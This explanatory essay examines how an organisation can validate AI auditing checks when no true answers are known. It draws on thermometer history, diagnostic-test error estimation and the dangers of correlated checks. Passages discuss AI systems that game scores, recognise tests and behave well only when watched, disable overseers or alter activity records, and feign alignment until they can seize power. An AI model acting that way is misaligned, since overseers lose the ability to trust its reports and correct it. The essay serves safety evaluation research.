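Marks thinks benchmarks like AuditBench could give alignment researchers an agreed way to measure whether a new idea is an improvement, as people who design training algorithms already have. Alignment researchers mostly lack one, so they argue about which approaches are promising and defer to a few prominent colleagues. He proposes that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of test models. Anyone can repeat the test when the auditors are AI agents, whereas people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. He adds that the existing test models weren't yet good enough for this and would have to change as AI systems do.

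Ngo strongly disagreed. He argued that great science comes from new concepts that the old measures can't capture, and that a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people. Nobody could have specified in advance which problems the theory of evolution would solve. Marks agreed about bad measures, but replied that Ngo had given no particular reason to think this one was bad. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Ngo's objection is about how a young science should develop, and the foundation could accept it and still want to know how often a method finds flaws.

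Greenblatt's objection matters more to the foundation. He found the proposal reasonable, but he worried most that the test models would be quite unlike the cases that concern him. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so questioning them in many ways works very well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the systems he worries about most. The AuditBench results fit his view of current models, since the best tools were ways of prompting. Internal evidence might therefore be more useful than the benchmark suggests against a system that conceals its aims well, or it might fail there too.

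Fabien Roger, who led the work on measurement tampering, thought the most important part was building good test models. He expected a method to succeed almost always or almost never on any given test model, so raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would matter less than finding a flaw that every existing method misses.

Marks himself sees a large risk that researchers will develop methods that work only on models with planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make a planted flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. A detector may also be responding to the training itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that flagged a model trained to game its scores. Nearly all of that model's extra training concerned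 grading, so the researchers could not easily tell whether the method had detected a hidden tendency to cheat or just the training in that area. One remedy is to train a second model equally heavily on honest work in the same area and check whether the detector flags it too.

### When the goal itself is unclear

Internal evidence might show which definition of a goal the system is using, but it can't settle which definition is right. If specialists disagree about whether "sound" allows evidence from schools that chose to join the reading programme, the system's activations won't resolve the disagreement. But suppose the activations represent whether each study was randomised, and changing that representation changes the verdict. The foundation would then know that the system gives weight to randomisation, and could decide whether it should.

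The foundation can also look for influences that no reasonable definition would allow. The specialists may disagree about self-selected schools, but none of them thinks a conclusion becomes sounder because the reader likes firm conclusions. If removing the system's representation of the reader's preference changes its verdict from "sound" to "doubtful", the system wasn't reporting the evidence faithfully under any of their definitions. The researchers don't need to know the correct verdict to run this test, but they do need to find the right representation and remove nothing else. If the verdict stays the same, the preference may still be affecting it through a part of the model they missed.

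The system's own goal may also be unclear. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps people predict what it does. They give the example of someone who says he left his keycard at home. There may be no definite answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. The same could be true of the system's goals. "Report what the evidence supports" and "report what careful specialists would accept" lead to the same report on almost every question it has been given, and its activations might fit both equally well. The two goals would lead to different reports only where the specialists are all wrong, and the system's training may never have included such a case.

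## Combining imperfect checks and extending them to work nobody can check

Each of the checks so far can miss a bad system, but the foundation might hope that several used together would catch what the others miss and so replace a reference standard. Physicists once had to do something similar, because they needed to choose a thermometer before anyone could say what the true temperature was.

### Choosing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

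Eighteenth-century physicists marked their thermometers at the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water, 0 and 100 on the modern scale. Between these points, thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly as it warmed, physicists had to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

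The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on his 2004 book. People infer a quantity they can't observe from one they can, using a rule that connects the two, but they can't test the rule without already knowing the unobservable quantity. The foundation has the same problem when it infers how sound a report is from a reader's mark.

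In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to solve the problem by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He calculated that the mixture's temperature should be halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale, where water boils at 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton later disputed this, and nobody could test it without a reliable thermometer.

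In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. An object can't have two temperatures at once, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. When his air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made of a different kind of glass, read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to 340°C, so Regnault used air thermometers for high temperatures.

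Regnault's test was a consistency check, and passing a consistency check doesn't prove an instrument right. Several types of thermometer might have passed and still disagreed with one another. Granados Mateo writes in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer behaved more consistently than its rivals.

Regnault's air thermometer even relied on a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. This was acceptable because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result. The foundation could similarly use an AI judge it doesn't fully trust for a small part of an audit, such as confirming page references.

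Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. Our sense of hot and cold helped people make the first thermometers, which then showed where that sense was mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* argues that this circularity isn't vicious, and that it looks unjustified only to someone who insists on starting without assumptions.

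This history is encouraging for the foundation, but thermometers had two advantages over AI systems. Mercury expands the same way whoever reads the scale, whereas an AI may change its behaviour to please its evaluator. Regnault could also vary the glass or the density of the air and see whether it affected the readings, whereas the foundation may not know what two AI judges have in common. If both learnt from the same ratings, they may share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as it would be for two mercury thermometers made from the same glass.

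### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that experiments can settle such questions on their own. He began studying the search for gravitational waves in 1972, when the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them and others could not. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) restates the argument he drew from the dispute, called the experimenter's regress. We judge whether an experiment was done properly by whether it gave the right result. But when people disagree about what the right result is, they can also keep disagreeing about whose experiments were any good.

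A supplier whose system fails an audit can likewise argue that the specialists were incompetent. The foundation can't use the disputed verdicts to show that they were competent.

Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, replied that physicists have other reasons for trusting an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists many of them. Physicists check that an instrument reproduces something already known, change the object and look for the effect they predicted, and rule out other explanations. In Weber's case, six other experiments had failed to find the waves, and his critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results.

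Much of the argument concerned calibration, in which physicists feed an instrument an artificial signal to see whether it responds. Weber's detector could be calibrated with electrostatic pulses, but Collins argues that this might not have settled the argument, because Weber could have denied that a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. In *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin answers that the gravitational-wave dispute isn't typical of physics experiments.

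The errors an auditor plants in reports are also artificial signals, so Collins's objection applies to them to the extent that they differ from the system's own errors. If the foundation plants a shared data set under several names and specialists find it, the supplier would struggle to explain why they would miss a real one.

By 1981 Collins had given up trying to prove that scientific facts are social constructions, and claimed only that data can't force agreement in the short term while someone is willing to dispute them. When new detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he was convinced within days. The foundation has to decide in the short term, so before the audit it should get the supplier to agree on which planted errors are a fair test of the specialists. The supplier can still complain afterwards, but less convincingly.

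Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the example of small dots in cells that look the same under several kinds of microscope. If the microscopes were creating the dots, it would be a remarkable coincidence for different physical processes to produce the same pattern. Medical statisticians have turned a version of this idea into a calculation.

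### Estimating error rates with no true answers

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, evaluate a new medical test when the existing test also makes mistakes and nobody knows who is really ill. They give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease.

Suppose the foundation checks for flawed reports in two ways. An AI judge reads each report, and a separate program searches the tables in the underlying papers for repeated numbers. The foundation applies both checks to a large set of simple reviews and a large set of complex ones, and gets the following percentages.

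| Result | Simple reviews | Complex reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag the report | 7.3 | 32.5 |
| Only the AI judge flags it | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Only the program flags it | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| Neither flags it | 73.3 | 42.5 |

Each column has to add up to 100, so it contains three independent numbers, which makes six in all. There are also six unknowns: the share of flawed reports in each set, and for each check, how often it misses a flawed report and how often it flags a sound one. If θ is the share of flawed reports, β₁ and β₂ are the two miss rates, and α₁ and α₂ are the two false-alarm rates, then

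probability that both flag a report = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂.

Similar equations give the other rows. Solving them shows that 10 per cent of the simple reviews and 50 per cent of the complex ones are flawed, and that each check misses 20 per cent of flawed reports and flags 10 per cent of sound ones. With these rates, the first entry in the table is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073. The foundation has learnt how accurate both checks are without knowing whether any particular report is sound.

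The equations always have a second solution, in which "flawed" and "sound" are swapped and the checks are wrong far more often than right. To rule it out, someone still has to know one small fact about the truth beforehand, for instance that the existing check is better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease, and that the standard test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the new one 3.1 per cent. An earlier study at the sanatorium covered 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. The standard test missed 3.0 per cent of these cases and the new one 3.3 per cent.

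That agreement is good, but it concerns only the miss rates, and it came from an example that doesn't clearly meet the method's conditions. Hui and Walter assume that the two tests make mistakes independently of each other, both among people who are ill and among people who aren't. They consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tuberculosis tests measured the skin's reaction on the arm.

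*Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, a 2005 paper in a veterinary journal, lists the method's assumptions, which it calls the Hui–Walter paradigm. There must be two or more populations, each test must be equally accurate in all of them, and the tests' errors must be independent. The foundation's checks could easily violate the last two assumptions.

Suppose each check misses 30 per cent of the flaws in complex reviews, where they are harder to spot, but only 10 per cent in simple reviews. The method then estimates a miss rate of about 33 per cent, which is higher than the true rate in either set. It also estimates that 20 per cent of the simple reviews are flawed, twice the true share.

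Shared blind spots cause the opposite error. Suppose the checks again have equal error rates, but one flawed report in ten contains a fault that neither can detect, and the checks treat the other flawed reports as before. Each check now misses 28 per cent of flawed reports, but the method estimates about 19 per cent. It also implies that only 3.5 per cent of flawed reports get past both checks, when the true figure is 13.6 per cent. In effect, it counts most of the flawed reports that both checks miss as sound.

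The foundation couldn't detect either mistake from its data, because with six numbers and six unknowns, the equations fit exactly. A third check would help, since three checks on two populations give 14 independent numbers and only eight unknowns, leaving six numbers to test the assumptions. But if all three checks respond to a certain kind of flawed report exactly as they do to sound ones, the foundation can't tell from the counts that such reports exist.

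Despite this weakness, the method is better than treating the existing check as perfect. Hui and Walter point out that doing so makes a new test look worse than it is, because every mistake by the old test counts as an error by the new one. For example, a check that caught errors the specialists miss would seem to raise false alarms. The foundation can also estimate error rates from two extreme groups, one in which almost every report is flawed and one in which almost none is. In the tuberculosis data, this simpler approach gave nearly the same results for the new test, with a miss rate of 3.4 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent instead of 1.6.

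### Why three checks may be little better than one

Suppose the foundation has three checks, each of which misses a bad system 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent, of the time. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all three rely on a false assumption, such as that the system can't tell when it is being tested, and that if so they all miss the bad system. The probability that it passes all three is

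0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072,

or about 10.7 per cent. That is 13 times as high as the independent figure, even though the foundation thinks the assumption is probably true.

In this example, the shared fault also raises each check's miss rate to 28 per cent. Even if we lower the other errors so that each check misses exactly 20 per cent overall, all three still fail together about 10.1 per cent of the time, almost always because of the shared assumption.

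Adding more checks that depend on the same assumption can't bring the risk below 10 per cent. A fourth such check that misses only 5 per cent of bad systems lowers the risk from 10.7 to 10.04 per cent. A fourth check that misses 40 per cent but doesn't depend on the assumption lowers it to 4.3 per cent. The foundation should therefore choose a new check mainly for how differently it works from the others, even if it is less accurate.

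Some shared errors can be measured. Suppose the foundation finds that two AI judges each miss 20 per cent of planted errors, and that both miss the same 12 per cent. If the judges were independent, both would miss the same 4 per cent. The second judge therefore catches only 40 per cent of what the first one misses, while an independent judge would catch 80 per cent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that more capable language models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. If the trend towards similar mistakes continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but a second judge will find the remaining ones harder to catch.

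The foundation can't measure every dependence with planted errors, though. If both judges miss some of the same flawed reports, a large enough sample will include some of them. But an assumption such as "the system can't tell when it is being tested" may be false for every case in the sample, and the foundation can't learn how likely that is by repeating the same tests. The 10 per cent in the example is a judgement about the world that no amount of data from the three checks can replace.

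### Correlated evidence about AI safety

Bowkis and colleagues argue that overlooking such dependencies between pieces of safety research could lead developers to release a dangerous AI system. Besides AI agents' shared training, they point to human reviewers' shared biases and to methods and concepts common to many research projects.

Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can be dependent even when no two of them are. Linking pairs of studies that have something in common therefore isn't enough to describe these dependencies. Suppose three checks each miss half of the bad systems, and on every bad system either exactly one check fails or all three do, with the four possibilities equally likely. Any two checks then fail together a quarter of the time, as two independent checks would. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent checks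 would. A tester who compared the checks only two at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were independent.

The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't will become unreliable at the same time. Nobody could predict this from a record of independent errors on older models.

Having an AI agent choose a few key studies would leave fewer dependencies to consider, but it requires trusting the agent's judgement about which studies matter. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing methods of supervision, such as debate, can combine uncertain and correlated evidence. A debate can expose a false step in a logical argument, but the overall probability in a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if no single step is false.

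They suggest two more practical remedies. Developers of safety assessments could use Bayesian belief networks, which explicitly map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as some safety engineers already propose. Researchers could also test whether AI agents accurately predict sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known. The foundation could try this with groups of past studies that turned out to share data, and measure how much the system's confidence drops when it is told about the overlap.

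Combining checks can still help. If the foundation's specialists, its record of opened files and the results of a later trial all support a report, they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Three AI judges and a peer-prediction score, which rewards judges for agreeing, could much more easily be wrong together.

### The transfer assumption

Even a perfect combination of checks would apply only to work that somebody could check. To draw a conclusion about the rest, a tester needs the transfer assumption, a fuller version of the assumption behind sandwiching. The transfer assumption is that *a system will pursue its goal about as faithfully in real use, on tasks nobody can check, as it did in testing, on tasks people could check.* It has to hold for as long as people rely on the test result, so it may also have to cover longer tasks and later versions of the system.

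Bowkis and colleagues divide a related assumption about training into three parts: that performance on an easy task indicates performance on the hard one, that this connection still holds in real use, and that the system performs as well in real use as it did in training. They worry less about the move to real use, because developers can keep training the system on the work it does there. However, developers would still need a way to score that work when the goal is hard to measure.

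After a good test result, it is easy to underestimate the importance of the assumption that the result transfers to tasks nobody can check. Suppose a system is faithful on 99 per cent of checkable tasks. The foundation thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this result transfers, and that if it doesn't, the system will be faithful on only 30 per cent of uncheckable tasks. The expected rate on uncheckable tasks is then 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 30 = 85.2 per cent. Raising the test result to 99.9 per cent would add only 0.7 percentage points, while raising the chance of transfer to 90 per cent would add 6.9, so more tests of the same kind are a poor use of money at this stage.

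Thermometers had a transfer problem too. In Siberia in the 1730s and 1740s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F on a mercury thermometer. The mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40°F, but the thermometer still gave a reading. In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. He used silver as an intermediate thermometer to convert his scale to Fahrenheit's, and the conversion put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F, compared with the modern figure of about 2,100 to 2,200°F.

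According to the NYU notes, Chang proposes two requirements for extending a measurement beyond its original range. The new standard should agree with the old one where both apply, and it should fit what people already know about the new range. Wedgwood's connection seemed to meet both, but it relied on untested assumptions about how evenly silver and clay changed with heat. His critics had several other methods, none well established, whose main strength was that they roughly agreed with one another.

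The foundation can apply the same requirements. Before using a new check on questions the specialists can't answer, it should compare the check's verdicts with theirs on the hardest questions they can answer. On the questions beyond them, it can at least reject results that make no sense, such as confidence in a verdict rising when half the good evidence is removed. Wedgwood's example suggests that a check that passes both tests is worth using but not safe to rely on alone.

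### Longer tasks and more capable systems

A system can do worse on longer tasks even if nothing about it changes. Suppose it has a 1 in 200 chance of cutting a corner at each step, independently of the others. It will do so at least once in about 10 per cent of tasks with 20 steps, but in more than 99 per cent of tasks with 1,000. A tester who has only short tasks can measure the rate per step and use it to estimate the risk on longer ones, provided that the rate stays the same.

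It may not stay the same, because developers may have to train a system differently for long tasks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that training an AI on long-term results in the real world, such as those of running a business, rewards acquiring resources and influence, since these help with almost any long-term goal. Enough of this training might produce a system with its own long-term aims, which would have reason to behave well until its developers could no longer change those aims. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent. Two years later he still considered it the most worrying possibility, but thought developers had not yet done enough such training to find out whether it would happen.

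The foundation's task is a mild version of this. Reading sixty papers takes many steps, but the system can do it well without gaining influence over anyone. If the foundation later put the system in charge of reading programmes for ten years and rewarded it for the results, its record on reports would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in that role.

Greater capability can also invalidate a test. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares studying today's systems to studying medicine only in mice, because testing a system that can't manipulate people doesn't reveal whether it would if it could. Hubinger adds that models learn to imitate many kinds of character, and training favours whichever performs best. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligent AI that hides its aims, so training removes that character, but a stronger model might imitate it well enough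 for training to reward it.

Results from weaker models can still be useful, but a tester should look for the point at which a new ability changes what a system can do without being caught. If no current system can convincingly invent a data file, a system loses little by admitting that a file is missing. The foundation should repeat the test as soon as a system can invent one convincingly.

### Systems that recognise tests

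In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Cold Takes uses this case to illustrate the danger that an AI will behave well only while people can correct it. Regulators could also measure emissions on the road, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI that is waiting to seize power.

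A capable language model can recognise a test from the wording of a task, without any special program for doing so. Apollo Research saw signs of this recognition in about half of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at the highest effort setting. Recognising the test may have changed the model's behaviour, which makes a clean result weaker evidence, although these signs don't show that it did.

Suppose a system misbehaves at a rate *b* when it thinks its work is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share *s* of the tests, the rate that testers observe is

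observed rate = (1 − *s*) × *b*.

With *s* at 50 per cent, an observed rate of 2 per cent means a real rate of 4 per cent. Three hundred clean tests would normally support an upper limit of 1 per cent on the real rate, but here only 150 count, so the limit is 2 per cent. If the system suspects 95 per cent of the tests, only 15 count and the limit rises to about 18 per cent. If it suspects all of them, clean tests provide no evidence about real use, however many there are.

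How often the system mentions being tested is an unreliable guide to *s*, because a system can suspect a test without saying so, or mention one and behave as it would anyway. Testers could instead look only at the runs where it expressed no suspicion, but the tasks that tempt a system most may also look the most artificial, in which case the remaining runs will be the least informative.

Training against bad behaviour makes test results harder to interpret. Cold Takes points out that when testers see less deception after such training, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. In the last case, the system would still behave well in most real work if people audited that work often enough, but this would give no assurance about work that nobody could audit.

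Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Hubinger suggests evaluating models on records of real work inside AI companies, although he expects that models will eventually notice that the records come from the past. A random audit of finished work avoids this problem, because the work was real. The foundation can therefore learn how its system behaves in ordinary use wherever the specialists can judge the result, but not whether the system behaves differently when it realises that they can't judge it.

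### Can researchers study the problem safely in advance?

Christiano is more optimistic about this than his 2019 essay might suggest. In a December 2022 discussion published by the AI safety company Conjecture, he argued that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the lab, in advance. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. He thought they could also measure whether a remedy works in a way that should carry over to an AI attempting to seize power. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. If it turns out to be a problem, he thought there was a more than 50 per cent chance that researchers could study it in the same way.

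In one experiment Christiano had in mind, an overseer corrects an AI whenever it tries to cheat. Researchers repeat the experiment with more capable AIs until one is able to disable the overseer. If the AIs behave well at every level of ability below that, and the first one able to disable the overseer does so with no failed attempts beforehand, the researchers will have seen the dangerous change happen on a small scale. Christiano expected such a result to persuade the main AI companies that the danger was real.

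The foundation could run a harmless version by giving several systems of increasing ability the same sixty papers and a record of which files they opened, while secretly keeping a second copy of the record. The more capable systems would have the skills to alter the first copy. If the weaker systems report honestly which appendices they skipped, and the first system able to alter the record does so, then the weaker systems' honesty was poor evidence that the stronger one would be honest.

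Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture doubted that laboratory results would hold in real use. For example, a deployed AI might keep notes on the internet, so researchers who examined only the model would miss part of its reasoning. Christiano asked why this change would coincide with the catastrophe instead of happening earlier, when people could still study it. He recommended methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes dangerous. Alfour's example still shows that a laboratory test should include the tools the system will have in use.

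Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks the main difficulty is instead that people will at some point give an advanced AI a real opportunity to escape their control, and will rely on it to refuse. They can't safely test whether it will refuse, and if it doesn't, they may not get another try. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

He thinks people can sometimes be confident anyway. He is sure that his best friend wouldn't kill him, though his friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon without a full rehearsal. An AI also only has to behave well on the dangerous opportunities it will actually meet, not on every one imaginable. But he lists several things that make it harder to be confident in an AI, including behaviour that people can't evaluate even in safe tests, systems that may be working against the testers, and fewer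 safe tests as systems become more capable.

Christiano and Carlsmith can both be right, because researchers can study a type of failure without testing the particular case that matters most. Carlsmith thinks testers have a great advantage over psychologists, since they can run an AI through huge numbers of controlled situations and see what changes its behaviour. If they could also establish that the AI isn't faking good behaviour, he thinks the remaining problem would be much easier, because they could study similar changes in safe conditions without an adversary hiding the results. But he adds that the available ways of ruling out faking could easily fail.

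Hubinger, writing in late 2025, thought the hardest version of the problem had not yet arrived. He considered most current models fairly well aligned, and said people could still understand a model's behaviour by reviewing it directly. They might need another model's help with long records, but only because of the length. The misaligned behaviour researchers had found was also easy to recognise, since models often wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning.

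His view is a good reason to collect evidence now, while people can compare easier checks with direct review. It is less reassuring about the foundation's reports, because a reviewer who reads the full record can see that the system skipped forty appendices but can't always tell whether a judgement based on all sixty papers is right. Greenblatt's AI reviewers were also much more likely to miss cheating when he hadn't told them to look for it.

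Hubinger expects direct review to become less reliable as models improve, so he proposes developing training methods on models that researchers have deliberately given known flaws. He suspects that results from these models will be the strongest evidence available when nobody can judge the final system directly. But deliberately created flaws may differ from those that arise naturally.

For the reading programme, the foundation can rely less on the transfer assumption by acting gradually. It can use the system's reports for small grants first, have specialists audit some of them, and stop if the results are worse than the tests predicted. A company deciding whether to give an advanced AI control over its own security can also begin with limited access. But an AI waiting for full control would behave well at every earlier stage, so the company could observe the behaviour it most needs to know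 about only after granting full control.
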